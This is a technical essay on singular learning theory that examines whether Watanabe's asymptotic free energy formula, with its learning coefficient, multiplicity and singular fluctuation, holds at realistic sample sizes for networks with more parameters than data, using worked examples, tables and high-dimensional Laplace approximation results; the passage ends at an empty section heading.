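# Does Watanabe's free energy formula hold at finite sample size for overparameterized networks?

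## Watanabe's formula and the two meanings of "overparameterized"

Singular learning theory is the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. The theory is largely the work of Sumio Watanabe, and its central result is a formula for the free energy, which measures how well a model, averaged over all its parameter settings, accounts for a set of training data. The formula includes a penalty for complexity that depends on the geometry of the set of best parameter settings, rather than on the number of parameters as in older statistics.

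Watanabe proved the formula for a fixed model as the sample size grows without limit. Large neural networks often have at least as many weights as training examples, and researchers disagree about whether the formula describes them at the sample sizes people use.

### Free energy

A Bayesian model consists of a family of probability distributions p(x | w), one for each setting w of its d parameters, and a prior φ(w), a probability density that records how plausible each w is before any data arrive. For a network, w is the list of weights. The likelihood of w is the product of the probabilities p(X_i | w) of the n training examples. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that it totals one; the outcome is the posterior. The rescaling factor is the marginal likelihood,

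Z_n = ∫ φ(w) p(X_1 | w) ⋯ p(X_n | w) dw,

and the free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, with natural logarithms throughout. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes Z_n as the probability that the model assigns to the sample before anyone chooses a parameter. A low free energy means that the model, prior included, predicted the data well.

For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed 100 times and lands heads 50 times. With a uniform prior on the bias, the particular sequence observed has a free energy of about 71.4. Under a model that fixes the bias at one half in advance, its free energy is 100 log 2, or about 69.3. The difference of 2.1 is due to the bias being unknown, and Watanabe's formula describes how such a difference grows with n.

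F_n splits the same way for every model and every n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule that F_n equals the posterior average of the total training loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

The training loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(X_i | w) over the examples. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution, which generates the data. Let w₀ be a parameter that minimizes L. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) measures how much worse w predicts, on average, than w₀. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, statisticians call the truth realizable, and L(w₀) equals the entropy S of that distribution.

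### Counting the nearly optimal parameters

Two numbers in the formula, λ and m, come from the prior volume of parameters that are almost as good as w₀. Write V(ε) for the prior probability that K(w) is below ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant.

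If a single parameter w has a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 and K(w) = w², then K < ε means |w| < √ε, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴ instead, then V(ε) = ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the nearly optimal parameters fill 1% of the prior in the quadratic case and 10% in the flatter quartic case. A smaller λ means more nearly optimal parameters. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when an already small tolerance ε is halved.

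The multiplicity can exceed one only if the model has at least two parameters. Levine's example is K(a, b) = a²b² on the square from −1 to 1. A tiny network with output a·tanh(bx) has essentially this excess loss when the function to learn is zero. The best parameters form a cross, since the output is zero whenever a or b is zero, whatever the value of the other. Under a uniform prior, V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so m = 2 and λ is only 1/2, even though the model has two parameters.

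Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, defines λ and m using the function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw of a complex variable z. The largest pole of ζ is at −λ and has order m. For the three examples, ζ(z) is 1/(2z+1), 1/(4z+1) and 1/(2z+1)², which gives the same λ and m as before.

Watanabe calls the truth regular for a model if L has a single minimizer and its matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. Otherwise the truth is singular for the model. In the regular case, the set where K < ε is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with radius of order √ε and volume of order ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. In the singular case, with a prior that is positive on the best parameters, λ is at most d/2 and often well below it. The quartic example has only one parameter and one minimizer, but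 it is singular because the second derivative is zero at that minimizer.

### The theorem and its conditions

The route from volume to free energy is short if one ignores the randomness of the sample. Factor the loss of the best parameter out of Z_n, and what remains is an integral of exp(−nK_n(w)) against the prior, where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀). Now put the population quantity K in place of K_n. The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is far above it, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. Watanabe's theorem establishes that, under suitable conditions, the randomness of real data changes only the bounded remainder:

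**F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).**

The symbol O_p(1) stands for a random quantity that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, list the conditions in full:

- The number of parameters d is fixed, and the parameters range over a closed and bounded set with analytic boundaries.
- The examples are independent draws from one true distribution.
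- The log ratio of the true density to the model's density is an analytic function of w, so that a convergent power series describes it near each point.
- The prior is a smooth positive function times an analytic one.
- The model has "relatively finite variance": the mean square of log p(x | w₀)/p(x | w) is at most a constant times K(w).

The variance condition forces all the best parameters to give the same distribution. Lau and colleagues point out that it holds automatically when the truth is realizable, but that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data. They add that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the formula can still hold when one fails. Practical networks most visibly break the analyticity condition, since the common ReLU unit, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, has a kink. The scale of the prior does not matter, because multiplying φ by a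 constant shifts F_n by a constant and leaves λ and m unchanged, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states in its check of the hypotheses.

In the regular case the formula reduces to n L_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n plus a bounded remainder. If the best-fitting parameter replaces the unknown w₀, the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models. Each parameter adds ½ log n. For the coin, d = 1 and ½ log 100 is 2.3, while the exact penalty is 2.1. The difference of 0.2 comes from the constant term, which can grow with d in larger models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, stresses that the BIC approximates the free energy in regular models but not in singular ones, where λ replaces d/2. Another constant in the theory, the singular fluctuation ν, helps determine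 the gap between training and test error but does not appear in this expansion, as *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) makes explicit.

### What is exact and what is asymptotic

Free energy matters for prediction because of an identity that needs no limit. A Bayesian predicts the next example by averaging p(x | w) over the posterior, and the probability this average gives to example n + 1 is exactly Z_{n+1}/Z_n. Take minus the logarithm and average over all samples. The result is

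E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n] − S,

where G_n is the test error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian prediction. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, emphasizes that this holds for an arbitrary true distribution and an arbitrary learning machine. It holds at n = 5 for a network with a billion weights. Summing it from n = 0 upward gives another exact statement: the expected free energy in excess of nS is the total of the expected test errors at all smaller sample sizes.

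The law that test error is close to λ/n assumes a realizable truth, and its error term is small compared with 1/n only as n goes to infinity. The law works well for a fair coin at n = 100, where λ/n is 0.005 and the exact expected error is about 0.0049. But subtracting the free energy formula at n from the formula at n + 1 is not enough to derive the law, because a bounded remainder may still change by more than 1/n between the two. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) give only an upper bound on the free energy in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, so they state the matching bound on test error with the condition "if the generalization error has asymptotic expansion".

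### Larger than the truth, or more parameters than data

Much of the confusion about whether the formula covers modern networks comes from the two meanings of "overparameterized." In singular learning theory, it usually means that the model has more units or layers than the true function requires, which is how Nagayasu and Watanabe define it. In most writing on deep learning, it means that the model has at least as many parameters as data points (d ≥ n).

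The network a·tanh(bx) shows that λ depends on the true function as well as the architecture. If the true function is tanh(x), the network needs its one hidden unit, and λ = d/2 = 1. If the true function is zero, the network doesn't need the unit, and λ falls to 1/2. In the second case the network is larger than the true function requires, regardless of sample size.

A network has more parameters than data when its parameter count d exceeds the number of examples n, regardless of the true function. A network with 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples qualifies even if the true function needs every one of its units. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that illustrates how much freedom this brings: a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labelling of n points in k dimensions. In practice, large networks reach zero training error even on random labels.

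The theorems mostly concern networks that are larger than the truth. Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that for a deep ReLU network

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

and that, for inputs from a bounded region, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data, however many superfluous layers the learner has. That is a strong result about the coefficient of log n. The theorem as stated puts no limit on how C may depend on the extra layers, and at moderate n a large C could outweigh everything the small coefficient saves.

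Watanabe's 2026 paper on wide networks needs to be read with the same care. Its theorem assumes that the number of hidden units H is far larger than the numbers of inputs and outputs, and that n is far larger than H. In its numerical example, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the bound on test error is about 13,737/n when all the weights are trained and 500,000/n when the first layer is fixed at random values. The fully trained network has two million weights. A sample of two million would be 200 times H, which meets the assumption about n, but both bounds leave out a remainder that vanishes relative to 1/n only as n grows with the network held fixed. The theorem therefore shows that singularities still matter in wide networks, but it gives no guarantee when n is close to d.

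### Two idealizations

People arguing about the formula also conflate two simplifications, either of which can fail while the other holds. One lets n grow without bound. The other replaces the training loss with the population loss. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain that the training loss is random because it depends on which examples were drawn, and that using the population loss averages out this randomness.

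In the earlier example, K = a²b² with a uniform prior, using the population loss removes all randomness. At n = 1,000, direct integration of exp(−nK) gives a complexity penalty of 2.09. The λ log n term alone gives 3.45, and including the log log n term overcorrects to 1.52. This model is therefore still some way from the asymptotic limit, even though it has only two parameters and a thousand examples.

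With more parameters than data, the population loss is a doubtful substitute for the training loss. A network that has memorized noisy labels has near-zero training loss but a large excess loss K. K_n is strongly negative at such parameters, so an integral of exp(−nK) gives little weight to a region that may contribute much of Z_n. This discrepancy fades as n increases for a fixed network, but it need not fade if d increases along with n.

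For any one network, the theorem guarantees that λ log n eventually outgrows the remainder, because the remainder stays bounded and log n does not. But log n grows slowly, only doubling from 6.9 to 13.8 between a thousand examples and a million. The theorem gives no estimate of the remainder's size, which may rise with d. A user of the formula needs to know how large n must be, for a network with a given d, before λ log n dominates the complexity part of the free energy.

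## The lower-order terms and how they grow with the number of parameters

The free energy formula groups every term after λ log n and (m − 1) log log n into a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. One can calculate this remainder for simple models, and in some of them it is comparable to or larger than λ log n at any realistic sample size.

The calculation is easiest with the population loss. The complexity part of the free energy is then −log Z(n), where

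Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The noise in real data adds a random correction, which comes after the derivation.

### From the largest pole to the free energy

The integrand exp(−nK) depends on the d parameters only through the value of K, so the integral reduces to one dimension. Let v(t) = dV/dt be the density of states, the rate at which the prior volume V(t) of the region K < t grows with t. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, sets out the two integrals that matter. With the sign of z used here, they are

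Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt and ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

Z(n) is the Laplace transform of v, and ζ is its Mellin transform. The largest pole of ζ determines how v behaves near t = 0, and we then integrate v to get Z(n).

Finding the pole takes a change of coordinates. Hironaka's resolution of singularities theorem gives local coordinates y in which K is a product of even powers y_i^(2k_i) and the volume factor is a positive function times a product of powers |y_i|^(h_i). Each coordinate then contributes an integral of |y_i|^(2k_i z + h_i), whose largest pole is at z = −(h_i + 1)/(2k_i). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_i + 1)/(2k_i), and the multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that share this ratio and vanish together at one point. For K = w₁² + ⋯ + w_d², polar coordinates are enough. They give K = r² and a volume factor of r^(d−1), which recovers λ =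 d/2 and m = 1.

Suppose that ζ(z) ≈ C/(z + λ)^m near its largest pole. The density of states that produces such a pole is, for small t,

v(t) ≈ C t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) / (m − 1)!.

Putting this into the Laplace transform and substituting t = s/n gives

Z(n) ≈ [C n^(−λ) / (m − 1)!] ∫ e^(−s) s^(λ−1) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds.

For very large n, log n dwarfs log s, and the integral approaches Γ(λ)(log n)^(m−1), where Γ is the gamma function, the continuous extension of the factorial. Taking minus the logarithm,

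**−log Z(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log[C Γ(λ)/(m − 1)!] + terms that vanish as n grows.**

The log log n term appears only when several coordinates tie for the smallest ratio. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, shows why with a different derivation, which writes Z(n) as a contour integral of Γ(−s) n^s ζ(s). The leading behavior of Z(n) is the residue at s = −λ. At a pole of order m, the residue involves differentiating n^s up to m − 1 times, and each differentiation brings down a factor of log n.

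The multiplicity m also controls how fast the vanishing terms shrink. When m = 1, they come from poles further to the left and shrink like a power of n. When m is larger, dropping log s next to log n generally leaves an error of order 1/log n, which only halves between a thousand examples and a million. Lin gives a formula for every coefficient in the full expansion, so for small models we can keep all the terms.

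### What sets the constant

The constant C depends on the prior and on the shape of the optimal set. Larsson studies a gradient flow with added noise, where the same integral appears, and gives its leading coefficient explicitly. This coefficient is an integral of the prior over the most singular part of the optimal set, meaning the points with the smallest local λ and, among those, the largest m. The weight at each point contains the factor Γ(λ)/(m − 1)! and depends on how K rises around that point. Multiplying the prior by a Gaussian factor exp(−γ|w|²/2) multiplies this weight by the same factor, so solutions with large |w| count for less.

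A larger set of equally singular solutions lowers the free energy. A prior spread over a very large region raises it, because its density at the solutions is lower. Neither effect changes the coefficient of log n, but either can change which of two solutions has more posterior probability at a given n.

In a regular model the optimal set is the single point w₀, and the constant is

−log φ(w₀) − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det I(w₀),

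where I(w₀) is the Fisher information matrix, here the matrix of second derivatives of K at w₀. Troiani and Murfet quote an upper bound on the average complexity in regular models that contains exactly these terms. All three can grow in proportion to d. If the prior treats the weights as independent, log φ is a sum of d terms, and log det I(w₀) is a sum over d eigenvalues. Furman and Lau point out that when every basin is quadratic, the exponent d/2 is the same for all of them and the meaningful quantity is the constant, which curvature determines.

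For the coin in the previous section, the prior density is 1 and the Fisher information at a bias of one half is 4. The constant is therefore −0.23, which matches the gap of 0.2 found there.

### What the noise in the data adds

With real data, K_n replaces K. At a given w, the noise n(K_n − K) is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size is √(nV), where V is the variance of one term. The relatively finite variance condition bounds V by a multiple of K, so the noise is at most of order √(nK). Most of Z(n) comes from parameters where nK is around 1 (at least when d is small), and there the noise is around 1 as well. Where nK is larger, it outgrows √(nK). The noise therefore shifts the free energy by a random amount that stays bounded as n grows. If the variance condition fails, this comparison no longer holds and the free energy takes a different form, as *Review and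 Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) notes.

For regular models, Levine gives the limit of the whole remainder as a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. The random part reflects how much better the best-fitting parameter fits the training data than w₀ does. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, the random part is zero and the exact penalty relative to a fair coin is 2.1. With 60 heads, the chi-squared value is 4, so the random part is −2 and the penalty falls to 0.09.

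Half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom has mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2). In a regular model with a million parameters, this term averages −500,000 and has a standard deviation of about 700 across samples, even though it stays bounded in probability as the sample size grows.

Levine describes the limit in singular models as a function of a Gaussian random field on the resolved parameter space. It is generally not Gaussian or chi-squared. In Lin's statement of the theorem for discrete data, its average converges to a constant as n grows.

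### A singular example: K = x²y²

Take K = x²y² on the unit square with a uniform prior. Only the sizes of x and y matter, so this has the same volume function as the cross-shaped example in the previous section. As before, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², λ = ½ and m = 2, and the coefficient C is ¼. The density of states is exactly ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t) for t between 0 and 1, and the Laplace transform gives

**−log Z(n) ≈ ½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) + 0.81.**

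The error in this expression is exponentially small in n. The 0.81 is −log(√π/4), and the 1.96 comes from the log s term that the general derivation dropped. Lin's coefficient formula gives both numbers.

The extra logarithm comes from integrating over y and then over x. For fixed x well above 1/√n, the integral over y is about √π/(2x√n). Integrating the factor 1/x from 1/√n to 1 then gives ½ log n. In this range, every stretch of the arm between x and 2x contributes equally, however close it is to the crossing, and the number of such stretches increases with n.

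| n | Exact value | λ log n | With log log n | With log log n and constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.09 | 3.45 | 1.52 | 2.34 |
| 10⁶ | 4.96 | 6.91 | 4.28 | 5.10 |
| 10¹² | 11.24 | 13.82 | 10.50 | 11.31 |

At a million examples, the leading term is 39% too high. It comes within 10% of the exact value only at around n = 10³⁴. Even with the constant included, the formula is off by 0.13 at a million examples because it omits the 1.96. That error does not fall below 0.05 until n is about 4 × 10¹⁶.

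The prior can reverse the sign of the error. If x and y range uniformly from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, then λ and m stay the same, but the complexity becomes

½ log n + 4.61 − log(log n + 11.17) + 0.81.

At n = 10⁶ this equals 9.11, so the leading term is now 24% too low. The 4.61 is minus the log of the prior density at the crossing, the most singular point. The longer arms affect the result only by changing 1.96 to 11.17. The effect of that change disappears as n goes to infinity but still matters at n = 10⁶.

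A larger model can be built from k independent copies, so that K = x₁²y₁² + ⋯ + x_k²y_k² with 2k parameters. The integral then factors into k identical integrals, so −log Z(n) is exactly k times its value for one copy. Lin proves that when losses on separate parameters are added, their learning coefficients add, and their multiplicities add with one subtracted for each addition. This gives λ = k/2 and m = k + 1.

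Every term grows by the same factor, so making the model bigger does not change the relative error. With k = 1,000 and n = 10⁶, the leading term is 6,908 and the exact value is 4,963, so the absolute error is about 1,945, compared with about 2 for one copy. Leaving out the 1.96 causes an error of 0.13 for one copy and 133 for 1,000 copies. Reducing that error to less than 1 would take n of about 10⁸⁵², because log n must be about twice the number of copies. If each copy also has its own independent data noise, the average of the random term grows in proportion to k and its spread in proportion to √k.

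This example shows that a bounded remainder can still matter in a large model, even though λ is large. It does not model how real networks scale, because their units interact.

### A regular example with a million weights

The second example has no singularity at all. Consider a linear model with d independent inputs of unit variance, Gaussian noise of unit variance and a true output of zero. Its excess loss is K = |w|²/2. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². Each weight then contributes a separate Gaussian integral, and for every n and d

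−log Z(n) = (d/2) log(1 + nσ²).

The asymptotic expansion replaces 1 + nσ² with nσ². Its leading term is (d/2) log n and its constant is (d/2) log σ².

The complexity depends strongly on σ². Researchers commonly give the weights entering a unit a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that the unit's output stays a similar size as the network gets wider. A linear model with d inputs is a single such unit, so setting σ² = 1/d imitates this scaling and gives an exact complexity of (d/2) log(1 + n/d).

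With d = 10⁶ and n = 10⁵, the exact value of −log Z(n) is about 47,700. The leading term is 5.76 million, about 120 times too large. Adding the constant, −6.91 million, gives −1.15 million. But −log Z(n) cannot be negative, because Z(n) is an average of numbers no larger than 1.

The expansion fails here because it assumes that the data are far more precise than the prior in every direction. The prior already confines each weight to within about 0.001 of zero, while a hundred thousand examples on their own would locate a weight only to within about 0.003. The data therefore add little to what the prior fixed about any single weight.

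Other variances give very different results for the same d and n:

| Prior variance σ² | Exact value | λ log n | λ log n plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,059,048 | 5,756,463 | 8,059,048 |
| 1 | 5,756,468 | 5,756,463 | 5,756,463 |
| 1/1,000 | 2,307,560 | 5,756,463 | 2,302,585 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 47,655 | 5,756,463 | −1,151,293 |

All four priors appear in some form in work on networks. The first row has a standard deviation of 10, which Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) use in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* when they sample the weights of image classifiers. The second row has unit variance, which Watanabe uses at every width in the 2026 comparison of fixed and trained first layers. The third row is width scaling for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which also has a million weights. The last row is width scaling for one unit with a million inputs.

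The values in the first two rows are for the population loss, which measures the error in every direction of weight space. The expansion is almost perfect in these rows, even with ten times as many parameters as examples, but this doesn't show that the formula holds for a real sample, because 100,000 examples leave at least 900,000 directions unconstrained.

An exact formula in the same paper by Watanabe makes it possible to measure the difference. It covers a network with H fixed features, trainable output weights with a unit-variance prior, and a true function of zero. Per output, the average complexity is

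½ E[log det J + tr J⁻¹] − H/2,

where J is the identity matrix plus the sum, over the training examples, of the products of each pair of features. A direction that no example touches has eigenvalue 1 in J and contributes nothing. Applied to a million independent Gaussian inputs and 100,000 examples, the formula gives about 638,000, against 5.76 million for the population loss. With prior variance 1/d, the same calculation gives about 9,700, against 47,700.

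With σ² = 1/d, the expansion is accurate only with a lot of data, even in the population version. Once n is well above d, the error left after including the constant is roughly d²/(2n), so getting it below 1 takes about d²/2 examples, or 5 × 10¹¹ for a million weights. The leading term alone would be accurate to within 10% only once n reached d¹¹, or 10⁶⁶ for the same d.

A remainder that is bounded in n can therefore still be in the millions. For the last prior in the table, the constant is −(d/2) log d, which grows faster in magnitude than the number of parameters.

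### Laplace's method when the dimension grows

For regular models, statisticians have studied how large d can be relative to n using the Laplace approximation, which replaces the log of the integrand with its second-order expansion at its peak and integrates the resulting Gaussian. When that expansion includes the prior, the approximation is exact in the linear example at every n and d, because the loss and the log prior are both quadratic. The expansion in n failed there because it also treats the prior as constant near the peak. Research on high-dimensional Laplace approximations mostly concerns a separate source of error, the cubic and higher terms of the log-likelihood.

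In a rough calculation, if the curvature at the peak is n in every direction, most of the posterior mass lies about √(d/n) from the peak. The cubic term in the exponent is then at most of order n(d/n)^(3/2), or √(d³/n), which is small when d³ is far below n. For a typical draw from the Gaussian, the term is at most of order d/√n, which is small when d² is far below n. Both conditions appear in the literature.

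*Laplace and Saddlepoint Approximations in High Dimensions* (2021) extends work by Shun and McCullagh, who wrote in 1995 that useful general theorems for arbitrary high-dimensional integrals did not seem feasible at the time. Progress since then has come from adding assumptions. For regression with a small set J of active variables, *Laplace Approximation in High-dimensional Bayesian Regression* (2015) bounds the relative error of the marginal likelihood itself by a multiple of √(|J|³ log³ n / n), uniformly over all the sparse models.

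Vladimir Spokoiny's *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) replaces the parameter count d with an effective dimension p, which can be moderate even when d is huge. The error is of order √(p³/n), so the approximation is accurate when p³ is far below n. A common version of effective dimension sums, over all directions, the share of posterior precision that comes from the data rather than the prior. In the linear example with σ² = 1/d, that share is 1/11 and the effective dimension is about 91,000, far above the cube root of n, which is 46. The Laplace approximation is still exact in that example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Mixed Laplace approximation for marginal posterior and Bayesian inference in error-in-operator model* (2023) calls the cubic condition very limiting for high-dimensional models and looks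 for weaker conditions when only a few parameters are of interest.

Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, credits Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick with the breakthrough that relaxed the requirement from d³ being far below n to d² being far below n. In 2022 they proved an upper bound on the error proportional to d/√n. Katsevich splits the error into a leading part of order d/√n and a remainder of order d²/n, and shows that in a logistic regression with Gaussian inputs the error is at least of order d/√n, so the requirement on d² cannot be weakened in general. With 100,000 examples, a model must therefore have far fewer than 316 parameters. A regular model with a million parameters would need far more than 10¹² examples.

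These bounds measure the total variation distance between the posterior and a Gaussian, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (2024) separates this problem from approximating the free energy, and points out that an expansion of the integral can reach any desired accuracy for smooth functions if one keeps enough terms. Under similar smoothness assumptions, the first correction to log Z(n) is at most of order d²/n. Approximating log Z(n) to within a small fraction of 1 therefore still requires d² well below n. Much less data is enough for a small percentage error, because d²/n is already small compared with (d/2) log n when d is well below n.

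*High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (2026) goes further and bounds the remainder of the expansion up to the point where the integral stops concentrating around its peak. For a quadratic peak, the integral concentrates within a distance of about √(d/n), which is small only if d is well below n. This bound does not contradict Katsevich's limit, which applies to the Gaussian approximation without the correction terms.

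Models with at least as many parameters as data points are outside all of these regimes unless the prior sharply reduces the effective dimension. Laplace's method fails for singular models for a more basic reason, however large n is relative to d. It needs an isolated peak that curves downward in every direction. For K = x²y², the curvature along each coordinate axis is zero, and every second derivative is zero at the origin.

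Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, describe the same limit in singular learning theory. They write that most existing results hold the dimension fixed as the sample size grows, and so do not apply directly to overparameterized models. Instead of expanding the free energy, they derive finite-sample inequalities, in which the size of the constants matters just as much.

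## Singular fluctuation and the gap between training and test error

The learning coefficient λ determines the Bayesian test error at large n. The training loss, which is the figure people usually have, differs from the test error by an amount that depends on a second constant, the singular fluctuation ν.

### Functional variance and four kinds of error

Parameters drawn from the posterior give a range of values of log p(X_i | w) for each training example X_i. The functional variance is the sum of the posterior variances of these values:

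V_n = Σ_i Var_w[log p(X_i | w)].

*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) defines ν as the limit of ½E[V_n] as n grows. For the coin that lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, V_n is 0.995. Its limit is 1, so ν = ½.

A Bayes prediction averages p(x | w) over the posterior, and a Gibbs prediction uses a single parameter drawn from the posterior at random. For each, the table gives the expected loss minus the entropy S, multiplied by n, for a realizable truth in the limit of large n.

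| Prediction and data | Any model covered by the theorem | Regular model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, test | λ | d/2 |
| Bayes, training | λ − 2ν | −d/2 |
| Gibbs, test | λ + ν | d |
| Gibbs, training | λ − ν | 0 |

The gap between test and training error is 2ν in both the Bayes and Gibbs rows. The Bayes rows are ν lower than the Gibbs rows because minus the log of an average is smaller than the average of minus the log, by about half the variance of the log.

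The regular column uses λ = ν = d/2, and a direct argument confirms it. The best-fitting parameter's total loss is d/2 lower than that of w₀ on the training data and d/2 higher on new data. A posterior draw lies about as far from the best fit as the best fit lies from w₀, which adds another d/2 to the loss on both datasets. The Gibbs results are therefore 0 for training data and d for new data.

### Why ν is missing from the log n term

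If we raise the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, the data count for less, and the free energy becomes −log ∫ φ(w) ∏ p(X_i | w)^β dw. Its derivative with respect to β is n times the Gibbs training loss at that β. Watanabe shows that the expected value of (this derivative − nS) tends to λ/β − ν(β), where ν(β) is the singular fluctuation at power β.

Integrating over β recovers the ordinary free energy. Between β = 1/n and β = 1, the term λ/β contributes λ log n, while ν(β) contributes only a bounded amount. The range below 1/n also adds a bounded amount, because the posterior there is still close to the prior. So ν affects the constant term but not the coefficient of log n. In a regular model, ν contributes −d/2, the average of the random term in the previous section.

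Differentiating a second time gives the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood, which averages λ + ν′(1) at β = 1. It is easily confused with V_n, which sums the posterior variances of the individual log-likelihood terms and averages 2ν. The two differ even in regular models, where the variance of the total is d/2 and the sum of the variances is d. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* treats them as equal and interprets ν as a specific heat, which in physics measures how energy responds to temperature. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) offers a similar interpretation.

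### Estimating test loss from training data

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds the missing gap back to the training loss:

WAIC = Bayes training loss + V_n/n.

WAIC's expected value matches the expected Bayes test loss up to an error that is small compared with 1/n. Computing it requires only samples from the posterior, not λ or ν. Watanabe also proves that WAIC agrees, to order 1/n², with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others and averages the losses.

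To illustrate the theorems, Watanabe fitted a tanh network with three hidden units, three outputs and 18 weights to data generated by a network with one hidden unit. Across 100 samples of n = 200 examples each, the average excess losses, multiplied by n, were 5.3 for test, −10.2 for training and 5.6 for WAIC. From these runs he estimated λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9. Both would equal d/2 = 9 in a regular model with 18 weights.

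WAIC is less reliable on any single sample. The theory implies that the test error and the WAIC error (WAIC minus the training loss of w₀) add up to 2λ/n plus a smaller remainder, so a sample with an unusually low WAIC tends to have an unusually high test error. In the tanh experiment the correlation between them was −0.87.

The singular fluctuation can also be smaller than λ. For a single output with mean w², unit Gaussian noise and a true mean of zero, K(w) = w⁴/2 and λ = ¼. For large n, the variable u = √n w² has posterior density proportional to u^(−1/2) exp(ξu − u²/2), where ξ is a standard normal variable that summarizes the noise. Here ν is half the variance of u, averaged over ξ, and numerical integration gives ν = 0.173. The value of λ alone therefore does not determine whether the test–training gap is larger or smaller than 2λ.

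For a regular model that cannot represent the true distribution, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* gives ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where I is the average outer product of the log-likelihood gradients and J is the curvature of the population loss. No comparably general formula exists for singular models. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) describes the relation between ν and singularity theory as unknown, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometrical meaning of ν the same way.

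### How far the training loss can fall

A simple bound that holds at every n shows when the training formula must fail. Suppose the model has one output and known Gaussian noise of unit variance, and the truth is realizable. The entropy is then ½ log 2π + ½. No prediction, Bayes or Gibbs, can assign an example a density above 1/√(2π), so no training loss can be below ½ log 2π. The expected training loss can therefore be at most ½ nat per example below the entropy (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

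The asymptotic formula puts the Bayes training loss (2ν − λ)/n below the entropy. It can be accurate only if

**2ν − λ ≤ n/2.**

In a regular model, 2ν − λ is d/2, so the condition is d ≤ n. If a regular model had a million weights and 100,000 examples, its training loss would have to be 5 nats per example below the entropy, which is ten times the largest possible gap.

For classification, the loss cannot fall below zero, so the condition becomes 2ν − λ ≤ nS. This is much stricter when the labels are nearly deterministic. With 50,000 examples and a label entropy S of 0.01 nat, 2ν − λ can be at most 500.

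The bound does not settle the main question for singular models, because λ and ν can both be far below d/2. A network with a million weights and 10,000 examples satisfies the Gaussian condition if 2ν − λ is at most 5,000. A small λ alone does not guarantee this. Even if the network meets the condition, the formula may be inaccurate because the neglected remainder may be large.

The formula also conflicts with a common pattern in large networks, in which a fixed model's training loss stays a constant amount c below the entropy as n doubles. The formula would then require 2ν − λ = cn at both sample sizes, but ν and λ do not depend on n. A network that fits the noise in its labels equally well at 10,000 and 20,000 examples is therefore outside the asymptotic regime over that range, at least for training loss.

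### Exact fits and the failure of WAIC

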